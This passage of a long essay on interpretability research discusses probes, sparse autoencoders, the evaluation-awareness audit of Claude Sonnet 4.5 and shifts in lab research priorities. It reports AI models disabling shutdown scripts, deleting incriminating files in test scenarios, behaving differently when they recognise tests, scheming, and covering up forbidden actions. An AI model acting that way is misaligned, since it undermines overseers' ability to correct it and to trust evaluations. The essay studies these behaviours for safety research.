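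Smith and colleagues expected companies to find many such uses in monitoring their most advanced models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists probes against misuse among the practical successes of working with model internals. It calls them cheap and effective monitors but doesn't give their error rates in use.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 in an experiment may still do poorly in production, where harmful requests are rare and false alarms can outnumber them. Wu and colleagues made their detection test more realistic by adding 3,600 negative examples for each concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, which supports choosing probes over SAEs but is little evidence that the false alarms would be tolerable. The DeepMind team held back two jailbreaks for its unfamiliar test set, but a deployed probe also faces users who keep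 inventing new ones until one gets through.

Marks would not count these monitors as a success for interpretability, because a probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain how the model works. That is a reasonable view of the finished monitors, but probing language models began as basic research. Researchers trained early probes to learn whether the models represented linguistic features such as grammar. Companies have since used the same simple calculation for monitoring.

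### Looking for hidden goals and unwanted concepts

SAEs did better in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the hidden-goal experiment that Nanda and colleagues approve of. The investigators did not know what kind of goal the model had, so they could not collect labelled examples to train a probe, but SAEs helped them extract the goal.

The investigators also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to instil the goal, and these were obviously suspicious. Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query and does not require access to the model's activations, also did well. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought, so he came to see interpretability as a whole as a less important research direction. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the same approach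 would work on a real model with a hidden goal. The revealing documents could be a tiny part of the training data, and a goal might also develop without any document that describes it.

Marks sees a better opportunity in cases where researchers know which concept they want to remove but cannot get data that isolates it. His example is a program that guesses people's professions from short biographies, trained on data in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. The program may learn to rely on gender, since the data contain no counterexamples. With an SAE, a person can look through the features the program uses and switch off those for gender. This worked in an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. But deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies also worked well, which made Marks less confident that the method will work on harder cases. Another participant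 in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because developers could put the effort into creating better data instead.

Casademunt and Juang worked on a harder version with Google DeepMind researchers. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and the rules did not allow them to change the data, which excluded the easy solution of deleting words. After several ideas failed, they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely.

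Sometimes there has been no need to look inside. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a list of maths problems. The behaviour looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. (Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even then.)

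### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files during a gap in record-keeping. The earlier Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how Anthropic tried to work out how much the good score depended on this evaluation awareness.

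The researchers first compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training, using an SAE to see which features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Several of the features whose activity rose most were about fake or fictional content. On the invented scenarios, they measured activations only while the model was reading, before it had written anything, so its own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

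Another comparison needed no SAE. Logit diff amplification, a method from researchers at Goodfire, exaggerates the difference between two models. Each model assigns a score to every possible next word, and the method combines them as

amplified score = new + α × (new − old).

Setting α to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 gives a version that exaggerates the differences between them. The exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was being tested more often than the real model did, and often sooner.

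The researchers then ran the scenarios again for each of 14 directions, pushing the model's activations the opposite way. Ten of the directions were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, they gave the model the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and then the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and subtracted one list from the other to get the direction.

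All of these interventions made the model mention tests less. The misbehaviour rate rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was 1–5% or stayed at zero. Equally strong interventions against ten randomly chosen SAE features produced no misbehaviour, so strength alone was not enough to cause the effect.

These numbers are small, so eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 15%. The often-quoted figure of roughly 8% is also the highest of 14 results. The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero throughout on a set about financial crime. Even under the most effective intervention, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did with no intervention.

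*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore goes too far in saying that the tests measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment, since they measured some of both. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* is more careful, concluding that the results do not suggest that the model is secretly misaligned. In most of the failures that the interventions induced, the model went along with harmful instructions, and Anthropic found no sign that it was planning to deceive anyone. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles. That is less sinister than deception, but it would still make the tests misleading, because the model may get no such reminder when a real user asks for something harmful.

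The experiment could not rule out that steering impaired the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision at all, which is unusual even for a model that misbehaves. The features also predicted misbehaviour only weakly when Anthropic tested them without steering on an earlier version of the model.

Still, no simple method would have answered the question. Reading the transcripts shows that a model suspects a test, but not what it would do if it didn't. More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to write, partly because models can recognise text that another model has generated. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 from outside, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured. Anthropic had access to the activations, so it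 could roughly estimate how much evaluation awareness affected the results of its own tests. It released the model anyway, called for more realistic tests, and recommended that such audits become a standard check on advanced models before release.

### What the audit owed to basic research

Nanda and colleagues report that the most effective intervention came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it despite the effort that had gone into them. People who want more basic research and people who want less can both cite this result as support.

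Subtracting one list of activations from another makes sense only if concepts lie along directions. If a network stored "fictional" differently in every context, the difference between two short sentences would have been useless in a long scenario about company emails. Wu and colleagues trace the idea of directions to 2013 work on word vectors by Mikolov and others. Programs of that time represented each word as a list of numbers, and subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave something close to the list for "queen". Other researchers later found directions for more abstract concepts. Google DeepMind researchers, for instance, identified one that controls whether a model refuses a request, and showed that removing it stops the refusals.

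On this view, the audit depended on more than a decade of research whose value for auditing nobody could have predicted. Curiosity also played a part in the audit itself, which Nanda and colleagues say began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Steering along many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it misbehave, so the team had to explore further before they understood what was going on. It would have been hard to describe that work in advance in a proposal with fixed milestones.

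The opposite view is that the field could have skipped SAEs and still had this method, because the idea of directions is older than the SAE programme. The expensive part of basic interpretability research in recent years has been the attempt to break activations down into complete dictionaries of features. Nanda and colleagues say that while they were working on SAEs, they would certainly have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier, but subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another worked better. The 2013 work on word vectors is also not a clean example of research protected from practical demands, because the vectors were immediately useful in language software.

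The SAE helped the audit somewhat by identifying the growing features for fake content. One of these was among the two most troubling directions in a separate set of longer, multi-step tests; the other came from the prompt pair about fictional and real scenarios. But the model's suspicions were already explicit in most of its answers, so the researchers would have known what to look for without an SAE.

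The audit is good evidence for the value of research that establishes general facts about how networks represent concepts, but weak evidence for the value of the much more expensive search for a complete list of those concepts. Both count as basic research, so a funder who protected "basic research" as a single category would have paid for both.

### Tools from 2026

Anthropic's newer tools are mostly for reading activations. One of them, the 2026 Jacobian lens, lists words for what a model is representing in its middle layers. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A good lens would show "Texas" in the middle layers even if the model never writes it.

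A Jacobian is a table that records how much each of a function's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. A network's Jacobian differs from one piece of text to the next. The lens averages these tables over a very large number of positions in text to produce a single table that researchers can apply to any activations at that layer.

The average gave every position equal weight, including some with very noisy sensitivities. Ayonrinde and Lindsey corrected this in their improved version. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones, computed a table for each cluster and then learned how much weight to give each table. In practice the weights mostly excluded the bad clusters. The improved lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original and a rival version did. However, this comparison was between lenses, so it does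 not show a safety team how much a lens adds to reading the model's written reasoning, which takes fewer resources.

In December 2025 Anthropic described activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An investigator could use one to ask what a model is representing without first guessing the right concept. An oracle might give a fluent but wrong answer, so important answers would need a separate check, such as a steering experiment. Anthropic reported that kind of check in April 2026, when it showed that representations of emotion concepts it had found in Sonnet 4.5 influence what the model writes.

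Anthropic now regularly includes work of this kind in its audits. The group that examined Sonnet 4.5 later audited Claude Opus 4.5. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model from 2026, also includes analyses of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, a published summary of part of the card. The card also reports tests of behaviour. One of these, which needs no access to activations, checked whether the model rates a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, and found a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

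### Who reports the successes

Outsiders can check interpretability's failures much more easily than its successes. Anthropic built Sonnet 4.5, designed most of the tests that the model passed, ran the experiment that cast doubt on those tests and wrote the report. Marks and colleagues created the model and the rules for their auditing game. The main disappointing results came from work on Gemma, an open model with openly available SAEs. Wu and colleagues at Stanford also published their data and trained dictionaries.

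That does not make the successes doubtful in themselves. Anthropic reported the test on which steering had no effect and the weak predictive power of its features, neither of which helped its case. But developers choose which investigations to publish, without listing everything they tried. If a team attempts thirty applications and writes up the three that work, readers can learn a lot about those three but not how often interpretability helps. Selective publication can also hide successes. A company with a very good misuse detector has a reason not to explain how it works, since the details would help people evade it.

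Weak comparisons can make the published successes look better than they are. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly misled the team. Each time, the SAEs' advantage disappeared once the researchers had worked hard enough on a simpler method. They had wanted SAEs to do better, and a team that stopped a few weeks earlier could have published a success in good faith.

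Independent researchers have begun to study the Sonnet 4.5 result in other models. Hua, a researcher in the MATS programme, described a similar project in which he and his colleagues trained models to behave differently when they are being evaluated. Because they trained in this difference, they know how each model behaves when it does not detect an evaluation, which Anthropic did not know about Claude. They can therefore check whether steering brings that behaviour out.

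## Why have laboratory teams moved toward near-term safety tasks?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had changed direction over the previous year, partly because it was disappointed with attempts to understand networks completely. A year later, Anthropic's team mainly cited new problems in its own models and others'. Critics had already emphasized Google DeepMind's case.

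### Earlier sceptics

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants disagreed about how much of a model an explanation must cover before it helps with safety. Researchers can measure coverage by replacing part of a model with a simple program that follows their explanation. They then see how much the model's loss, its error in predicting text, goes up:

share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − loss of the full model)

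The baseline is the loss when that part is replaced with something crude, such as its average output. One participant's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that discourages the model from repeating words. The explanation recovered 77% of the component's contribution, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Induction heads are well-known components that continue patterns from earlier in the text. The participants guessed that a program doing only that would recover 10–20% of the heads' contribution.

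The sceptic in the dialogue thought that even a score of 90% would be too low, because weak models already get most of the way to the performance of strong ones. Suppose, using invented figures, a crude predictor has a loss of 7.00, the older GPT-3.5 has 2.10 and GPT-4 has 2.00. An explanation of GPT-4 that achieved a loss of 2.10 would cover 4.90 of the 5.00 gap between the crude predictor and GPT-4, a score of 98%. The missing 2% might contain everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 cannot, including anything dangerous. The sceptic's rough estimate for GPT-3.5 was also 98%, and the sceptic wanted explanations to reach about 99%.

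The other participant replied that GPT-4 probably gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, and that researchers could study those directly. But the participant also said that listing every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one would probably require 99.9%. This is a large concession because a guarantee against deception was one of the main hopes behind ambitious interpretability. Partial explanations might still answer particular questions about a model.

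The sceptic wanted each line of research to have either a practical test of its progress or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful. The sceptic was willing to subsidise methods that met this condition, even if they could not yet compete with simpler ones.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a complete explanation was possible. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he pointed out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, he argued, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation short enough to grasp would leave out rare cases, and he expected many of the risks to come from those.

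This is a good argument against a single short explanation of a whole model, but the explanation of one decision could still be short. Engineers find the lines that caused a fault in programs too large for anyone to hold in mind, and much of a model's file presumably stores facts that have nothing to do with why it deleted a particular document. The argument is stronger against trying to prove that a model will never deceive, because that would require checking the rare cases too.

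Hendrycks also thought the field had a poor record. In a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when they changed the task's format slightly. He called the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to get less money, though he did not want all exploration to stop.

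He wrote this in May 2025, before Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that verdict is out of date. However, the audit supports the alternative he proposed in AI Frontiers, which was to start from patterns across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or suppress, instead of tracing individual circuits. The audit used steering vectors, which are patterns of that kind.

### Google DeepMind's case for a change

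Safety motivated the reverse engineering of neural networks from early on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped this work would explain current safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate those of future models. Google DeepMind's team still wanted to make powerful AI safe, but no longer thought researchers had to understand networks completely first.

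*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* begins with the team's disappointment. It credits the field with real discoveries, such as signs that models plan ahead, but says they all came from very incomplete understanding. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still leave a substantial error when they reconstruct activations, and making them larger hasn't removed it. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use other programs, so a full explanation would have to cover much more than one pass through the network.

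The team suspects that a network has some clear structure, which drives its most noticeable behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers have had success explaining the clear structure but have made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to leave the messy part unexplained if it can limit the harm that might result. The 2023 sceptic would presumably object that strong models differ from weak ones in the messy part.

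An outside account, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, describes a similar loss of confidence across the field in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model's features and got different results. Some features that seemed to represent a clear concept turned out to respond to text with a loose connection to it, or no logical connection at all.

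The team's second reason was that models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had theorised for years that models might behave differently when they recognised a test, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. By late 2025 they could investigate the problem in a model that people were about to use. They had also become better at training a chosen fault into a model, which let them check their conclusions against a known answer.

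So the team recommends starting from a safety problem and working toward something testable. For example, researchers who want to know whether future models will behave well need those models to behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The team calls this kind of intermediate goal a North Star. Since the future models don't exist yet, the researchers choose a proxy task on a current model, which is to find behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test and then suppress that recognition. Before starting, they should ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star.

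A proxy task can mislead people who try too hard to do well on it. In this example, the researchers should choose the steering vector that best suppresses the model's recognition of the test, and only then measure misbehaviour. If they chose the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might just have found a way to make the model behave worse.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* has since reported that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would expect the opposite. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose seem to affect which way its behaviour shifts, so suppressing those beliefs will not necessarily reveal worse behaviour. OpenAI also warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Researchers may therefore have to replace a proxy task just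 as they get good at it.

People who accept proxy tasks still disagree about which ones to use. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post preferred models with artificial faults, because future systems may be more aware of their situation and may be scheming against their developers. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by starting a model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", but this may work only because current models don't recognize the trick. The commenter suggested teaching a model about the trick and then testing whether methods that examine its activations work better.

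In a reply, one member of the team accepted artificial models for narrow tests like that, but doubted that researchers would learn much by exploring one freely, because they might spend months studying a quirk they had trained into it themselves. The team therefore wants open-ended exploration to use real, recent models where possible.

Once researchers have a task, the team suggests they spend a few days trying the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, before developing new ones. Complicated methods have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and companies are less likely to use them on their largest models. The team would still welcome a complex method, including one from ambitious interpretability, if it demonstrably worked on an important task. It also thinks ambitious interpretability should have to pass such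 tests, but admits this view is more controversial.

### Two weeks of curiosity

The team allows projects that start from curiosity. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin carried out one under its supervision in the MATS training programme. To find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length, they compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models mostly predicted similar words, with the big differences at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step.

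The base model was also fairly good at reconsidering when Venhoff and Arcuschin supplied the word "Wait". They guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this task in advance, but it could have shown that their explanation was wrong.

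*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends setting a time limit on exploration in advance. The team aims for two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once or try another approach to the same problem. The team allows more time for work with slower experiments, such as designing new kinds of network. When Nanda presented the policy in his talk, he said that most research directions are not fruitful and that researchers need something to help them "fail fast".

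Whether it is wise to drop research directions quickly depends on how early the good ones show promise. Suppose that one direction in ten is worth pursuing, and that three months of work always reveals whether a direction is good. A team that spends three months on each direction can try four in a year, so its chance of finding at least one good one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A team that drops directions that show no promise after two weeks can try 26. Its chance is 94% if every good direction shows promise within two weeks, but 23% if only one good direction in ten does. The two teams have equal chances when about one good direction in six shows promise that early.

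These figures are invented, and they leave out the time it takes to follow up a promising result. The real proportion is hard to determine, because researchers who drop a good idea after two weeks usually don't learn that it was good.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a different approach, used by Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic. The team would take an interesting question and try whatever came to mind, including probes, steering and features, until it understood what was going on. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and he was wary of focusing on them too much.

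One of his team's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. Christina Lu and her colleagues spent a month or two on it without a clear goal. They eventually found that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to track how much it was acting as the assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at the assistant end made it harder to trick into misbehaving. Google DeepMind's team admits that the project might have gone nowhere if they had insisted on a task from the start.

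It offers two reasons why Lindsey's team could safely be less strict: the team had unusually good judgement, and it was often the first to look inside a new model, where there was plenty to find. Outside researchers seldom get such early access to new models, so on this advice they should explore less freely than company employees do. But they are also under less pressure to fix the next model before its release, so they might be better placed to spend a long time on one question.

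### What the argument assumes

Google DeepMind's team says its argument depends on the team's priorities. It mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to turn out well, and it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It also gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years, because it thinks those cases are the most important to influence and that AGI built that soon would be the most similar to today's models.

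Someone who expects AGI much later may not share this urgency. The team thinks frequent testing would be valuable even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers complete faster when they can tell what is working. The team therefore has two separate reasons for pragmatic interpretability: it wants results within about ten years, and it prefers to test its work often. A critic would have to answer both.

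The team also expects the first dangerous systems to look roughly like current language models. It concedes that more foundational research might be a safer choice if they don't. But people would still have to guess which findings would carry over to the new systems, and the team thinks much existing interpretability research would not carry over.

The team's advice is for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. If 90 researchers in a field of 100 do basic work, the next one may well do more good on applied problems, even if basic work is very valuable. The same advice could be wrong once 50 of them have switched. In 2025 the team believed that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven science, but found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular was overcrowded. It could not rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with more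 time, and did not want everyone to stop working on it.

Advice of this kind gets weaker as people follow it. By December 2026 Anthropic's team had moved the same way.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In spring 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a highly precise MRI scan of an AI system within five to ten years.

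The following year, the team whose work had encouraged this hope turned to shorter projects. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team's priorities had already shifted substantially over the past year. The limit of 6 to 18 months is on how long research should take to affect safety work. It doesn't require researchers to justify an idea every two weeks, so it leaves room for the kind of exploration Lindsey favoured in 2025.

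Laboratory teams have shifted partly because people can learn less from what models write. Companies look for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's answers and reasoning, but this works poorly if more of the thinking happens in activations that never become words. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

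This also affects Google DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written down its confusion in its reasoning, so the team could explain why it disabled a shutdown script. If a future model left out its confusion, reading its reasoning would not explain its behavior, and researchers following the advice would turn to its activations sooner.

Anthropic has been developing tools for near-term safety tasks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, which favors descriptions that contain useful information.

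The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers had to check them in other ways. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its output. On a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool beat the baselines, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. Working without that data is harder than Marks and colleagues' auditing game, in which suspicious training documents could reveal the answer.

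Lindsey's next reason is that models have caused real trouble. Claude and other models have directed cyber exploits at real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain the causes clearly to the public. Lindsey's team has put a lot of effort into investigating such incidents, including one during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber testing. A year earlier, Nanda had imagined a model putting a serious security flaw into monitoring software. He thought nobody would respond properly without a rigorous account of whether the model was confused or malicious.

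Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes a model to misbehave in unrelated ones, shows why this is difficult. A company that understood how these effects spread could change the training beforehand instead of looking for harmful behaviour in the finished model.

The team also continues some basic science as part of this work. It studies model cognition, including at more general levels than individual components, and generalisation, which is how the effects of training carry over to new situations. Research on generalisation could be quite fundamental and still help with the next model. The team would have less reason to study how networks store concepts if the work had no obvious bearing on training or monitoring.

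### Has basic research failed, or has urgent work grown?

Google DeepMind's team thinks the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks has made too little progress to justify the effort researchers were putting into it. The team doesn't say the same of all research aimed at understanding, and it supervised the study of reasoning models partly to find out what training had taught them. By late 2025, it considered the apparent success of its new approach the strongest argument for the change. Pragmatic work could be the better choice even if ambitious interpretability had gone reasonably well.

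Lindsey's reasons for monitoring and investigations concern growing demand, which does not imply that anything was wrong with the researchers' earlier work. That demand may not be temporary, because models may keep getting harder to read. Anthropic would also have been less willing to move people if it had expected complete understanding within a year or two. Its decision is therefore some evidence that complete understanding is still far off, but little evidence about whether researchers can eventually reach it.

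Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run models, so near-term safety work can grow without taking staff only from basic research.

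Meanwhile, basic research had just produced one of its most discussed results, Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire on single neurons. thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function, with a neuron's positive and negative activations counted as separate poles. thezvi calls this an important update but warns against comparing the 90% directly with Cammarata's 1.7% from 2023. thezvi also quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff from other fields were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers thought the work was fine.

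According to testingthewaters, Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its loss by only 2.9%. That would leave far fewer activations to explain for any given piece of text. By the 2023 sceptic's standard, though, even a small increase in loss could hide the abilities that matter most, and researchers would still have to explain how the remaining neurons work together.

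Researchers soon tested single neurons on safety problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did so as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which appeared ten days before Lindsey's update. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. These results were better than those of SAEs in several early comparisons, and neurons need no extra training, but the results don't give a company a reason to replace its detectors.

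Commercial interest was also growing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Company leaders can evidently still be enthusiastic about basic results, at least striking ones.

In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed open problems in interpretability. They thought researchers would have to solve many of these problems before the field could deliver many of its practical benefits. The problems remain largely unsolved. Pragmatic researchers have shown that some benefits can be achieved before the problems are solved. They have not shown that the other benefits, such as strong assurance that a model has no hidden goal, can be achieved without the basic work.

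### Pressure from employers

Google DeepMind's researchers say their change of direction was not driven by a need to prove their worth to Google, a question they raise themselves because a company team has an obvious reason to look useful. They cite their autonomy and add that people outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same approach.

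The second part of the answer is more convincing because readers can check it. The demand for practical tests was already in the 2023 dialogue, and Hendrycks had urged the field to judge itself by its record. Pressure from Google can't explain why those critics held their views, but it could have affected when the team came to agree with them. Researchers who work beside the people releasing Gemini will hear about its problems every week, and may come to see them as more important without anyone telling them to. The team also says its access to advanced models and computing influences which projects it chooses.

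At Anthropic, the company's needs overlap even more closely with those of safety. A company whose model has attacked someone else's computers needs a credible public explanation for legal and commercial reasons as well as for safety. The investigation may be excellent work, but the company may also have ordered it without any concern for safety.

The two teams did not reach their conclusions independently. The main example in Google DeepMind's manifesto was the work of Lindsey's team, and Lindsey and others gave feedback on the text before publication.

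## What is the case for continuing to seek full understanding?

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind's manifesto within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his own opinion, not necessarily his team's. He admits that people may never fully understand a neural network, but he thinks researchers should keep trying because the benefit would be so large and because they have made more progress than critics acknowledge.

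Other people want full understanding because they expect models to learn to evade simpler tools, or because they think that requiring researchers to state a path to impact makes breakthroughs less likely. Several of these arguments support good partial understanding about as well as they support full understanding.

### Telling an honest model from a scheming one

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues its own. If it recognises a test, it behaves as an honest model would, so passing the test says little about which kind of model it is. Bayes' rule shows how little:

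odds of scheming after a pass = odds before × P(pass if scheming) / P(pass if honest)

Suppose the odds that a model is scheming are 1 to 10, and that an honest model passes every test while a scheming one passes 99.9% of them. A hundred passes in a row multiply the odds by 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, which lowers them to about 1 to 11. If researchers instead had a check on the model's activations that flags 90% of scheming models and 5% of honest ones, a single clean result would multiply the original odds by 0.10/0.95, lowering them to about 1 to 95.

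Gao compares the difference to two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, run the program, and guess again. Each run yields a few bits of information, which may add up to a misleading picture. A debugger, which pauses the program and shows its internal state, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to do the same for questions such as whether a model is scheming.

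Partial tools can already do some of this. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned a test. But Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The tool's estimated rate of test recognition was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned a test.

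This partly supports Gao, because the model's answers alone would not have revealed what it recognised. But the tool doesn't explain how the network computes anything, so full understanding wasn't necessary. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool's descriptions may include thoughts the model never had.

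The 90% and 5% in the example above would also be hard to measure. Researchers would need models they know to be scheming, and the ones they have are mostly models they trained to misbehave. A detector might work on those and fail on a model that came to scheme on its own. A full account of the mechanism would avoid this problem because it would show what the model computes, rather than rely on a correlation learned from examples. This is probably the best reason to want more than a good detector.

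It is less clear whether anyone can obtain such an account. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued in 2025 that superposition and errors in existing tools rule out very confident conclusions, even about models that cannot deliberately hide their thoughts. He did not think these problems looked easier than those of testing a model from outside, especially since outsiders can also monitor or edit a model's written reasoning. The Decoder reported that covert misbehaviour became more common when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed remarks about being in a test from the reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Such editing requires a model to write down its reasoning, which newer models do less reliably.

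A commenter on Gao's post pressed him on what "full" understanding means. If one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind, the goal is out of reach, because a model absorbs much of the detail of the world. If the person only has to answer any particular question, given plenty of time, she must still show that no structure elsewhere in the network overturns her answer, so she has to account for all the detail again. If a well-supported but fallible answer is enough, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter had once been more hopeful about fallible answers, but lost confidence partly because networks compensate for damaged components and contain "negative heads", which counteract the answer that the rest of the network promotes.

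This objection most weakens the hope of guarantees. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of being sure that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly. Its author doubts that pragmatic work could change the overall situation as much. But a debugger gives no guarantees either. Programmers use one to find a particular fault in a program, most of whose code they have never read. Gao's comparison is therefore a good argument for much better tools for looking inside models, but a weaker one for explaining everything in them.

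### Knowing when a method will stop working

Suppose a company has a probe that detects lies in its current model. The probe might respond to the model's representation of falsehood, or to a hesitant style that happened to accompany the lies in the training examples. Both would score equally well on the current model. If the next model lies fluently, only the first kind will still work, and a team that knows which kind it has can predict whether its probe will fail.

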